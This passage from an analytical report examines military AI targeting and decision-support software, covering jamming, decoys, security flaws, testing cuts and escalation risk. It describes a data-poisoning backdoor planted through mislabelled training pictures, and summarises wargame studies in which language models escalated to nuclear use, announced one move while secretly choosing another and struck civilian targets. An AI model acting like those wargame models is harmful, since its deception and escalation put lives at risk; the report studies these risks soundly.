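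Some evidence suggests that China's military uses AI in training. The Decoder reports that Chinese soldiers already use it to simulate battlefields and model enemy behaviour. 張's *淺談中共「兵棋推演變革」*, published in a Taiwanese naval journal, names two decision systems used in wargames, 戰顱 ("war skull") and 先知 ("prophet"). It says they infer where hidden forces are but gives no combat test. No public evidence shows a Chinese headquarters running a campaign with software comparable to Maven or Delta.

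Chinese military media credit Maven with more automation than American sources do. According to China Military Online, Maven screened more than 1,000 key targets in Iran, cut the kill chain to minutes, assessed the damage automatically and planned second strikes. CSIS, however, says a person still monitors the effects of an attack, and General Caine said planning for the first day's targets had taken months or years. The Chinese article also lists weaknesses, including secret data concentrated in one place, laws that restrict sharing between allies, and more output than commanders can absorb.

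### What Chinese officers doubt in print

PLA writers have similar doubts about their own plans. PLA Daily's *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026), an article on uncertainty in AI-supported command, argues that AI has hidden uncertainty in every link of the chain of command rather than removed it. A commander could, for example, see a map that looks complete and not know which symbols are guesses.

朱 and 蔡 (2026), in *辩证看待精确指挥，探讨其内涵特点与实践路径*, warn against taking the ideal of "precise command" too literally. They argue that more data can create a new kind of uncertainty, and that a commander who waits for complete information will miss the moment to act. They also worry that senior officers who can see every detail will interfere and stifle their subordinates' initiative. The shared map that Ukraine uses to let local commanders act on their own could also let a general direct a platoon.

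*PLA Watch #18* (Morris, Gao and Cheng, 2026) describes Chinese warnings of a "Tacitus Trap", in which repeated errors or opaque software lead people to distrust AI-assisted decisions and the commanders who rely on them.

Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles for statements about AI and command. Articles stating that a human commander keeps the final decision over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period, so statements about human control grew little faster than coverage of the subject. The counts cover only what the army authorises in print, so they don't measure what officers believe.

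The official line conflicts with another motive for buying the software. Probasco and colleagues say the PLA sees decision support as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. Meanwhile, President Xi Jinping has removed many of the PLA's most senior officers. By early 2026, five of the six people appointed to the Central Military Commission with him in 2022 had gone, including the head of the department that plans operations.

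Lim argues that these purges could also make the data less reliable. Suppose 60 of a brigade's 100 vehicles work, but its frightened commander reports that 90 do. Planning software will then assign missions to 30 vehicles that do not work, and better algorithms will not help unless they can check the report against an independent source. Software that searches satellite images for ships is much less exposed to this problem because it does not depend on officers' reports about their own units.

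PLA Daily published about 340 articles on AI and data quality between 2018 and roughly 2025, and its mentions of fabricated data rose from six in all of 2025 to 24 in the first half of 2026. But Lim found no article that linked the fear of being purged to false reports, and those reports to the data that AI uses. Officers may understand the connection but be unable to publish it. If the army cannot discuss the cause in its own newspaper, it will find the problem harder to correct.

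### How much depends on the software?

| | Israel | Ukraine | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Produce more targets | Attack quickly what drones and soldiers find | Decide faster and make up for inexperienced officers |
| Main data | Intelligence records about people and buildings | Drone video, sightings, intercepts and satellite images | Requests cover sensors, news and social media |
| Who decides | Officers approve names from a list; the army says they examine each one | Usually the local commander | The commander, according to official writing |
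| Public evidence of results | Disputed accounts of errors and rushed review | One battalion's time from report to fire, and counts of strikes | Prototypes and wargames, no combat results |

The three countries face different enemies with different weapons, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one factor. The comparison suggests, however, that copying a useful feature from one system to another would achieve little unless the rules also changed. Delta, for example, attaches the original image and the name of the source to each target. Lavender's reviewers could have used such a record to catch mistakes, but only if they had been given more than 20 seconds and expected to open it.

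Delta would also be slower under different rules, even with the same map and detector. If three higher headquarters each took four minutes to read a report, approve it and pass it on, a four-minute attack would take 16 minutes, close to the old 20.

Andreasen thinks the main lesson of Delta is organisational, and Germany may soon provide a better test of that view. It is set to become the first NATO country to use Delta and will adapt it for its own forces, but without access to Ukraine's combat data, according to Mukhina (2026), in *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA*. If German units keep their existing chain of approval and their attacks still get much faster, the shared map matters more than Andreasen thinks.

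## What happens when an enemy interferes, and can testing show it beforehand?

The error in the Minab database entry was accidental, but in war an opponent also tries to cause errors, and picks the time and place where they will do the most harm. Armed forces can prepare for this by testing, but only against tricks the testers have thought of.

### Jamming and cut links

Drones, radars and headquarters exchange much of their data by radio. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequency so that the receiver cannot pick out the signal. Russian and Ukrainian forces jam each other's drones and satellite navigation.

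When an enemy jams a data link, the commander's map keeps showing the last positions received over it. Suppose a drone crew loses track of a launcher that can drive at 60 kilometres an hour. Ten minutes later it could be anywhere within 10 kilometres, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After twenty minutes the area is about 1,260 square kilometres, so doubling the interruption quadruples the search area. Roads and rivers limit where the launcher could have gone, but staff will only think of searching if the software shows them how old each position is.

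False navigation signals can do more harm than noise, because nothing seems to be broken. A drone that receives them keeps sending clear video but reports the wrong position, so the coordinates of any target it finds may also be wrong.

### Decoys and false reports

Camouflage lowers a detector's recall by hiding real targets, and decoys lower its precision by adding false ones. In 1999 Yugoslav forces in Kosovo set out dummy tanks and guns, and NATO pilots bombed some of them.

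In the earlier example, a video detector and a radar searched 100,000 vehicles for 100 launchers, and about 63 per cent of the alarms that both sensors raised were correct. Now suppose the enemy adds 300 decoys that look like launchers to both:

*85 launchers ÷ (85 launchers + 50 ordinary vehicles + 257 decoys) = 22 per cent*

The sensors still tell launchers from lorries as well as before. But a commander who attacks every confirmed alarm now needs 392 strikes instead of 135 to destroy the same 85 launchers. Other evidence, such as radio traffic or tyre tracks, can expose the decoys until the enemy learns to fake that too.

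Enemies can also stage radio calls, post false sightings online or fake the kind of civilian tips that Delta put to good use in Ukraine in 2022. CSET lists deception among the factors that skew the data behind decision support systems. Before attacking across the Suez Canal in October 1973, Egypt held so many exercises there that Israeli intelligence mistook the real build-up for another exercise. Software that looks for anomalies could make the same mistake if it learns what is normal from recent behaviour.

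False claims can also enter military intelligence through language models. *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China* (Walker, 2026) describes a human-written intelligence analysis that relied on false claims from an AI model. No enemy planted those claims, but an enemy might get a similar result by planting false claims in the sources a model searches.

### Poisoned data, intruders and data centres

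In data poisoning, an attacker gets altered or wrongly labelled examples into a model's training set. Suppose every training picture of a launcher with a white stripe on its roof carries the label "timber lorry". The model may learn to overlook striped launchers but still work normally on everything else. An ordinary test would miss this, because the test pictures probably contain no striped launchers.

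No confirmed case of an enemy doing this to a military detector in service appears to be public, though a successful attack might well go unnoticed. Haste makes such an attack easier. When American detectors failed on snow in Ukraine, companies retrained them overnight, which must have left little time to check where each new picture came from.

An intruder inside the network can read the target list and warn the units on it. Quietly altering coordinates or putting a friendly symbol on a hostile vehicle could do more damage than shutting the system down. Staff would notice a shutdown and turn to their backups, but they would go on using a map they didn't know was wrong.

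The documented intrusions in GAO (2025) concern networks and infrastructure, not military AI. Russia carried out cyberattacks in the days before and after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In 2024, American agencies assessed that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, was trying to gain a foothold in networks from which it could disrupt critical infrastructure during a crisis.

An enemy can disrupt data centres by attacking the outside electricity supply they depend on. It can also attack the centres themselves with missiles, since they are large buildings at fixed addresses. A second centre helps only if it does not share the first one's weaknesses, such as dependence on the same power station.

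### What still works without the network

Computers near the front can keep some functions going during jamming. Live drone video might need 5 million bits a second, while a line of text with a detection's time, place, label and score needs about 1,600 bits. If jamming cuts a link to 10,000 bits a second, software on the drone could still send six detections a second. Headquarters would have trouble checking them, because a single compressed picture of 100 kilobytes would take up the whole link for 80 seconds.

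Local software also cannot replace information and advice from elsewhere. A brigade cut off from higher headquarters has an ageing copy of the no-strike list, cannot see its neighbours' radar data and may have no legal adviser. The containerised computers that the Pentagon wants close to the fighting would keep models running there, but their data would also become outdated.

Paper maps work without power or a network. At an exercise in California in summer 2026, connection problems temporarily cut some soldiers off from parts of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the Army's new command platform. According to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), other soldiers kept whiteboard maps as backups because they were still learning to use their new tablets.

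Staff can rebuild a rough local picture on a whiteboard, but they cannot match the speed or volume of work that the software made possible. If 20 people with Maven have replaced a staff of 2,000, they cannot do the same work with paper and telephones. The headquarters would have to choose in advance which few tasks it will do by hand, then practise them. Without practice, it will gradually lose the old methods as the people who know them leave.

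### The Army's "very high risk" memo

NGC2 had more basic problems in 2025. Anduril, which makes drones and military software, was building the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies. On 5 September Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's chief technology officer, wrote in an internal memo that the Army should treat the prototype as "very high risk", because an enemy was likely to gain lasting, undetected access to it.

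Any authorised user of NGC2 could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025). An intruder with one soldier's account could therefore have reached everything in it. NGC2 also ran other companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious vulnerabilities in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment. In *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Pomerleau reported that Chiulli blamed "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

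Anduril called the memo an "outdated snapshot" and said normal development had already dealt with the problems. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform, which is consistent with what Chiulli wrote about other companies' applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of the process of sorting and reducing such risks. The Army also said it had mitigated several of the risks, according to Pomerleau.

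To the Army's credit, its own official found these problems in a prototype, before a war. But no follow-up assessment appears to be public, so outsiders can rely only on statements from the Army and the vendors that the fixes worked.

By August 2026, NGC2 combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Joe Welch, who oversees the Army's modernisation of command and control, told Axios that each application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it. These checks address Chiulli's complaint about unassessed applications. The officials Axios quoted did not say whether the platform now limits and records what each user opens.

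Security teams also keep scanning while the software runs. During one test, monitoring tools detected odd behaviour in an application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. Quarantine can stop an attack from spreading, but false alarms also take tools away from soldiers, and an enemy might provoke a quarantine to do the same. If each of 40 applications had a 1 per cent chance of a false quarantine on any day, soldiers would lose at least one on about a third of days (1 − 0.99⁴⁰).

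The official U.S. Army article *Army leaders* reports that two divisions have stress-tested NGC2 in "contested environments", a term that could cover anything from one jammed radio to a determined cyberattack.

### Why a good test result goes out of date

Suppose a detector finds 95 per cent of launchers in the open and 40 per cent of those under camouflage nets. If nine in ten launchers in the test pictures stand in the open, its recall is:

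*(0.9 × 95%) + (0.1 × 40%) = 89.5 per cent*

When the enemy responds by covering nine in ten of its launchers with nets, the detector's recall drops to 45.5 per cent, even though the software is unchanged. Unfamiliar snow or jungle also reduces accuracy, but an enemy can deliberately look for the detector's weak points.

Reporting the two conditions separately would show a commander how badly the system could perform. This would help more than testing on more of the old pictures, which would only measure the 89.5 per cent more precisely. Testers can also have a "red team" play the enemy and invent new tricks, although the real enemy may think of others.

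Each new version of the software also needs new trials. To be 95 per cent sure that a model makes a dangerous mistake in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, testers need about 300 independent trials without such a mistake (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5 per cent). At ten realistic trials a day, that takes 30 days. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires it to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release. The trials would take up that whole period.

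The strategy also set up a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing requirements not set by law. A presidential memorandum in June made the reliability and control of AI one of its four pillars, but named no office to ensure them and provided no money. Kane and Chaudhry think the Pentagon was right to clear away many old rules, but argue that its habit of testing a model once and deploying it indefinitely is obsolete because models keep changing.

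Frequent updates are often worth having. A six-month freeze for testing in February 2022 would have left American software unable to recognise Russian tanks in snow. One compromise is to run automated tests on every new version and save the slow trials with soldiers and a red team for major changes. The automated tests take hours and show whether anything has got worse.

Official advice has been moving toward ongoing testing. The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, called for continuous testing and threat assessment, including during training and operations. In a separate audit, GAO recommended repeated rounds of testing with user input throughout. The Pentagon accepted seven of that audit's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

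### Testing the person along with the software

A more accurate model can result in more errors getting past the people who review its recommendations. Suppose an old version gets 100 of 1,000 recommendations wrong and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors, so 20 get through. A new version gets only 50 wrong, but reviewers have come to trust it and catch only half of those, so 25 get through. A test of the software alone would show that errors had halved, even though more now get through.

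Enemy interference makes the reviewers' job harder, because they also have to notice that the software has stopped working properly. Whether they do depends on their training, their workload and what the screen shows them. Testers can only find out by jamming a real staff's systems during a busy exercise and counting the mistakes people make.

The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, writes in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that measuring operators' workload, fatigue and frustration is more critical than ever, and that surveys are often the only way to do it. Surveys can show that a screen is confusing, but they would probably not reveal the 25 errors, because people who trust the software too much have no reason to complain about it.

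### The office that checks the tests

Congress created that office, headed by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), in 1983 after a series of failures that included deadly malfunctions of the M16 rifle. An operational test puts ordinary troops and their equipment into conditions as close to combat as possible. The armed services run the tests, and DOT&E approves the test plans for major systems. It uses the results to evaluate both the equipment and the unit using it, and reports independently to Congress and the defence secretary.

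Its main judgements include whether a system is effective (can complete its mission), suitable (is reliable, safe and usable) and survivable (can withstand attack, including cyberattack).

| Judgement | Fiscal year 2025 | 2016–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 4 of 11 systems (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

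The numbers for 2025 are too small to establish a trend, but they show that independent tests find many problems. Systems that failed on survivability did so mainly because they were vulnerable to cyberattack.

The tests also have gaps. DOT&E judged ten of the 26 tests it assessed in 2025 inadequate or only partly adequate. In some tests, networks were off-limits to the people simulating cyberattacks. The office wants more jammers and radar emitters on its ranges to imitate the crowded airwaves of a major war, and more dummy vehicles with realistic camouflage and decoys. Staff shortages were limiting its red teams in 2022, according to DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, and in 2025 the office was still asking for more people.

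The annual report has entries for several older command systems but none for Maven or NGC2. The Army has held its own trials of NGC2, and Maven may also have been tested. DOT&E also sent Congress two reports on the Joint Fires Network, the platform that shares a budget request with Maven. But the public has no independent assessment of this kind for the software at the centre of the Iran campaign.

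### The cuts of 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader (Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025)). He wrote that an internal review had found work there that was redundant or not required by law, and that this was slowing the delivery of the best systems to troops. He expected to save $300 million a year.

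The office had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), which summarises a GAO audit. A defence official had earlier told DefenseScoop that it had 82 civilians. The office also dropped about 90 programmes from its oversight list, though the watchdog group POGO counts 99 in *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*. Some had been cancelled or merged, and others supposedly no longer needed oversight.

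Breaking Defense reports that the list had 173 programmes before these removals, but DOT&E's own date of 30 September suggests that it had 173 after them. The number of programmes per civilian rose from 1.6 to 2.8 on the first reading and from 2.5 to 5.8 on the second, so the workload roughly doubled either way.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they now oversaw more programmes, sometimes in fields they did not know, and that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. The office lost expertise in electronic warfare, among other fields, so fewer people are now qualified to judge whether a new command system would survive jamming.

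The cuts may matter most for programmes on a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition. DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of these programmes, yet by February 2026 its oversight list included only 15, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). DOT&E staff fear that the services could use this route to avoid some tests. GAO asked whether explicit oversight requirements are needed.

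Former officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* accepted that a smaller test office could speed up deliveries, but objected that the Pentagon would lose an independent judge. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) cites a news report that the test office's budget was to fall by 80 per cent. Carroll Quade, performing the director's duties, wrote in the annual report that the office had kept its objectivity and would combine tests to avoid duplication.

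Both sides may be right about speed. Nobody has publicly traced a combat failure to the cuts, but that is little reassurance because the auditors worry mainly about faults that go unrecorded.

### Limits before use, and a check after the strike

Commanders can act without waiting for the Pentagon's testers. CSET proposes that they decide in advance when, where and for what purpose staff may use decision support software, and prepare people to adjust its settings as conditions change. For example, a commander could suspend recommendations to attack moving targets whenever jamming leaves only one sensor connected.

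Operators would train on the software's limits, and those involved in lethal operations would have to pass an exam. Units would renew their certification regularly and share performance data with specialists. Each unit would also have an officer who records the software's flaws and users' mistakes, much as the services already record other mishaps. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would add teams at the major commands to help with data and evaluation.

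These proposals are sensible, but nobody has measured how many errors they prevent. They also require people, which is a problem for a headquarters that bought the software to reduce staffing.

Larry Lewis, who founded a centre on autonomy and AI at the Center for Naval Analyses and has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, puts more weight on what happens afterwards. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Lewis argues that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a person or a machine decides. In Lewis's experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can repeat such errors faster. An armed force that does not assess the effects cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

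Checking even a random sample of strikes would help. If investigators examined 100 out of 1,000 and found that four had hit the wrong target, the true error rate would probably be between 1 and 10 per cent. Showing that a new version had cut errors from 4 to 2 per cent would take more than 1,000 checks of each version, which is feasible in a campaign with 13,000 targets. The work would be slow because analysts cannot inspect rubble in enemy territory and would have to rely on images, intercepts and local reports.

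Investigators would also have to establish what the weapon hit and, if it was a building, who was inside. Damage assessment, the last step of the kill chain, usually determines whether the weapon destroyed the target. By that standard, a burning decoy can count as a success, and so can the strike in Minab, where the missiles apparently hit the building that planners had chosen.

DOT&E reports that the Pentagon is connecting its software for developing targets to its tool for assessing battle damage, which could be a natural place to record those answers. Lewis told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so they don't get them.

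## Does deciding faster win wars, or make them harder to control?

Tests, second reviews and checks after a strike all take time, and the usual argument against them is that the slower side loses. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, an essay from the US National Defense University, Annett (2026) predicts that differences in the quality and speed of decisions "will prove to be decisive".

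Destroyed weapons cannot fire back, so deciding faster is an advantage even without the confusion that Boyd expected in a slower opponent. Suppose two sides have 100 missile batteries each, and each battery has a one in five chance of destroying an enemy battery whenever it fires. The faster side chooses targets twice as quickly, so it fires two volleys before each volley from the slower side.

| | Faster side's batteries | Slower side's batteries |
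|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| After one round | 88 | 60 |
| After two rounds | 83 | 25 |
| After three rounds | 83 | 0 |

The slower side loses everything while the faster side loses 17 batteries, because each of the slower side's early losses weakens all its later volleys. If the missiles were more accurate, the slower side could lose its forces before its staff finished deciding what to do.

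The result changes if missiles are scarce. If each battery can fire only twice, the faster side destroys 40 batteries and then runs out of missiles. The slower side's remaining 60 batteries destroy 24 in return, and the battle ends at 76 batteries to 60. Speed also achieves little if the faster side cannot find the batteries, or if destroying them does not end the war.

There is some evidence that speed helps in battle. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla describes a 2019 wargame at Fort Benning in which a small defending force beat a much larger attacker. AI managed the defenders' reconnaissance, while people managed the attackers'. This was a single exercise, and Arquilla gives no timings or losses.

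AI gave aircrews a more direct benefit in the Iran war. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, credited it with getting threat warnings to them in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes, according to the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. These times are his estimates, but an aircraft flying at 800 kilometres an hour covers about 270 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the old warnings could arrive long after the crew had flown past the danger.

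### Thousands of strikes and no settlement

The same war is a harder test of whether speed brings victory. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, and Admiral Cooper said they had achieved their military objectives in under forty days by degrading Iran's ability to project power. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reports that the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding in June aimed at ending the war, but the talks then stalled. By August, two major diplomatic efforts had paused the fighting without producing a lasting agreement, according to Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026). In late November, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz, O'Connor writes.

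Cooper may be right about the military objectives, because a country can lose most of its weapons and still keep a war going. Suppose Iran had started with 1,000 anti-ship missiles and the campaign had destroyed 95 per cent of them. The remaining 50 could keep many tankers out of the strait, since few owners would risk having a ship hit.

In July the United States bombed targets around the strait for two weeks, and Cooper then recommended stopping. O'Connor reports that Cooper said the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". In the fuller account in Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026), which relays Axios, this referred only to the targets chosen for the two-week campaign. About 20 per cent of the targets identified during Operation Epic Fury remained. If the 13,000 already struck were the other 80 per cent, about 3,250 were left, enough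 for less than ten days of strikes at the campaign's average rate.

According to Ynet, Cooper saw no purpose in more limited strikes unless the president decided to return to major combat. The main obstacle was therefore not a shortage of targets or slowness in processing them.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were surprised when the war did not bear this out. Targeting software helps find as many valuable targets as possible, but it does not assess whether hitting more of them achieves anything politically. Feldstein argues that focusing too much on the number of strikes hurt the chances of a meaningful victory.

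Former officials replied in the same article that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed. On this view the strategy failed, and changing the software would have made little difference. General Caine told lawmakers in late July that "airpower has its limits". Ynet's *Trump’s top general seeks Iran war ‘off-ramp’ as US military options narrow* (2026) reports that sources told CNN Caine privately thought bombing alone was unlikely to achieve President Trump's aims, while Trump did not want to send ground forces. Caine's spokesman rejected these anonymous accounts.

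History supports the reply. Arquilla points out that bombing an enemy's homeland rarely won wars on its own before AI either. The US Air Force dropped more bombs on North Vietnam than fell on Nazi Germany, and the United States still lost. The 1999 campaign against Serbia is a partial exception, since it contributed to Serbia's withdrawal from Kosovo.

Feldstein also blames leaders, so the two positions are close, but they differ on whether the software encouraged the mistake. The software may have encouraged it, because a daily count of targets is an easy measure of progress and software can keep that count high. But there is no public evidence that the same leaders would have chosen a different strategy with slower headquarters.

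The long campaign also used up resources that faster decisions could not replace. Caine warned of a shortage of interceptors, the missiles that shoot down incoming missiles. By late August senior commanders were warning that the war was straining troops, ships and weapons stocks, according to Ynet's *'Too much, for too long'* (2026).

But Iran is a poor test of whether the faster of two evenly matched forces destroys the slower one. The United States had far more aircraft and missiles, an advantage it would have had even with slow headquarters. A war between the United States and China would be a much better test, and escalation would also be most dangerous in that kind of war.

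### How speed could lead to a war by mistake

The argument that speed causes escalation is based on shorter warning times. If an enemy can find and destroy a government's missile batteries within minutes, the government has only those minutes between the first signs of an attack and the loss of its weapons. This puts it under pressure to act on signals that may be wrong.

Suppose a government thinks it may be under attack. If the attack is real, waiting costs it an amount *L*. If the attack is not real, striking first starts a needless war that costs *C*. On this narrow calculation, striking first makes sense only if the probability *p* that the attack is real satisfies:

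*p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (C + L)*

If a needless war would do 90 units of harm, and waiting would do 10 if the enemy really is about to attack, a government should be at least 90 per cent sure of the attack before it strikes first (90 ÷ 100). If a faster enemy raises the harm from waiting to 60, the government needs to be only 60 per cent sure (90 ÷ 150). Given a warning that is 70 per cent likely to be right, it should wait in the first case and strike in the second, although the evidence is the same.

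The enemy faces the same calculation, and both sides know it. Each fears that the other may attack out of fear, so both see an attack as more likely. The economist Thomas Schelling described this problem in 1960, long before militaries had software to speed it up.

Faster decisions on both sides may also speed up escalation. One side's software might detect that enemy radars have switched on and recommend moving launchers out of their garages. The other side's software might then classify that movement as preparation to fire. If each move is 20 per cent bigger than the one it answers, the tenth response is about six times the size of the original move (1.2¹⁰). Ten responses take ten days if each staff needs a day, but only 50 minutes if each needs five minutes.

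If each move is 20 per cent smaller than the last, the tenth response is about a tenth of the size of the original move, and deciding faster calms the crisis sooner. Speed affects how quickly a crisis escalates or calms, but whether it escalates depends on how each side chooses to respond.

In a 50-minute crisis, leaders lose the time to change their minds. In July, Trump leaned for days towards much larger strikes on Iran. Vice President Vance and Caine raised concerns about escalation at a White House meeting, according to Scripps News' *Vance, Caine raised concerns about escalating war in Iran* (2026). Allies in the region warned that Iran might attack their energy plants. Trump then paused the bombing while Omani officials travelled to Tehran to negotiate. The discussions behind the pause took days, and although it did not end the war, it avoided a larger attack that several senior officials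 thought unwise.

Some supporters of faster decisions recognise this drawback. Annett writes that AI can speed up commitment to a decision in ways that "compress opportunities for political intervention". Annett would let machines take the initiative in some phases of a conflict but require human approval for decisions that could escalate it. This is sensible, but staff may not recognise those decisions in time. For example, they may consider it routine to move a launcher to protect it, while the other side may think the move looks like an attack.

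### The case that better information prevents attacks

The same software could also show that a warning is false. It might find that the enemy's launchers have not left their garages, or that its radars switch on for an exercise every autumn.

The warning with a 70 per cent chance of being right has odds of 7 to 3. Suppose satellite images then show no activity at the missile bases, and that this is five times as likely if there is no attack as if there is one. The odds fall to 7 to 15, a probability of about 32 per cent. That is well below the level at which even the government with more to lose would strike.

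Faster analysis can also give leaders more time. If missiles take 30 minutes to arrive and analysts need 15 of those to assess the warning, the leaders have 15 minutes left. If software cuts the assessment to two minutes, they have 28. They benefit only if they use the extra time to check the warning and discuss it, instead of responding 13 minutes earlier.

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm because five missiles seemed too few for a real first strike and ground radars did not confirm the launch. The radars could not have confirmed it until some minutes after the satellite report. The case supports both sides of the argument, since a second source of information helped, but only because nobody acted before it was available.

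People also make hurried mistakes with slower technology, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did in 1988 when they shot down an Iranian airliner. There is little evidence from real crises on whether AI makes such mistakes more or less common, so researchers have turned to simulations.

### Language models as national leaders

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In the same year Lamparth and colleagues compared versions of GPT with 214 national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted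 when details of the scenario changed. The models in both studies are long out of date, but few later studies have compared models with people in this way.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in total. Each model made 14 appearances, because it led both countries in the game against itself. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

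| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from a feature that imitated accidents. With a small probability, the program replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one and notified only the side whose action it had changed. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the program turned both into all-out war. Accidents of some kind happened in 86 per cent of games. The opponent could not tell them from deliberate attacks, which is the danger described in the escalation argument.

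After a nuclear action of any kind, including a threat, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing.

Deadlines made a large difference to how GPT-5.2 played. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against rivals and used tactical nuclear weapons in one of six appearances. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight. The deadline was the turn on which the game would end, and the model had no less time to think before each move. The result therefore shows what a model may do with a last chance to avoid defeat, but it doesn't show whether having five minutes to assess a warning makes escalation worse.

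Payne also notes that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. There were only 21 games, and no people played the same game for comparison. Arquilla attributes the results to AI's lack of moral abhorrence of nuclear war. The models may also have treated the exercise as a game to win, in which nobody would die.

### Strikes on hospitals and refugee camps

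*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested which targets models choose. In each of 90 simulations, a single model controlled six invented countries over 14 turns of an air conflict. Each country could take up to three actions per turn from a list of 30. Five of these were strikes on civilian targets: a hospital, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a residential city and a commercial airport. Another five were strikes on targets with both civilian and military uses, such as bridges and power stations.

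| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | About 67% | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About 17% | 0.90 |

These numbers look less extreme when compared with the total number of actions. In each simulation, six countries take three actions on each of 14 turns, or 252 actions in all. A program that picked actions at random would attack civilian targets 42 times on average (252 × 5 ÷ 30). Even Llama 3.1 did so less than a tenth as often, so the models mostly avoided such targets. Still, a human staff that deliberately attacked a refugee camp once in 252 decisions would be committing a grave crime.

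The average number of civilian deaths expected from strikes on civilian and mixed-use targets also rose during the simulations, from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The estimates rest on only three past attacks for each type of target, so they are useful mainly for comparing models and turns. If the pattern holds elsewhere, testing a model on one question at a time would miss its worst behaviour.

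Drinkall acknowledges that the list of actions may have encouraged violence, since half of the 30 were military. The study also had no human players, so it cannot show whether officers given the same list would have done better.

### The same question, a different answer

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, measured how much a model's advice depends on how the question is put. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half on escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team then varied the country seeking advice and added sentences, such as one about a threat to the state's survival. They ran every version five times on each of eight models, which produced about 380,000 answers.

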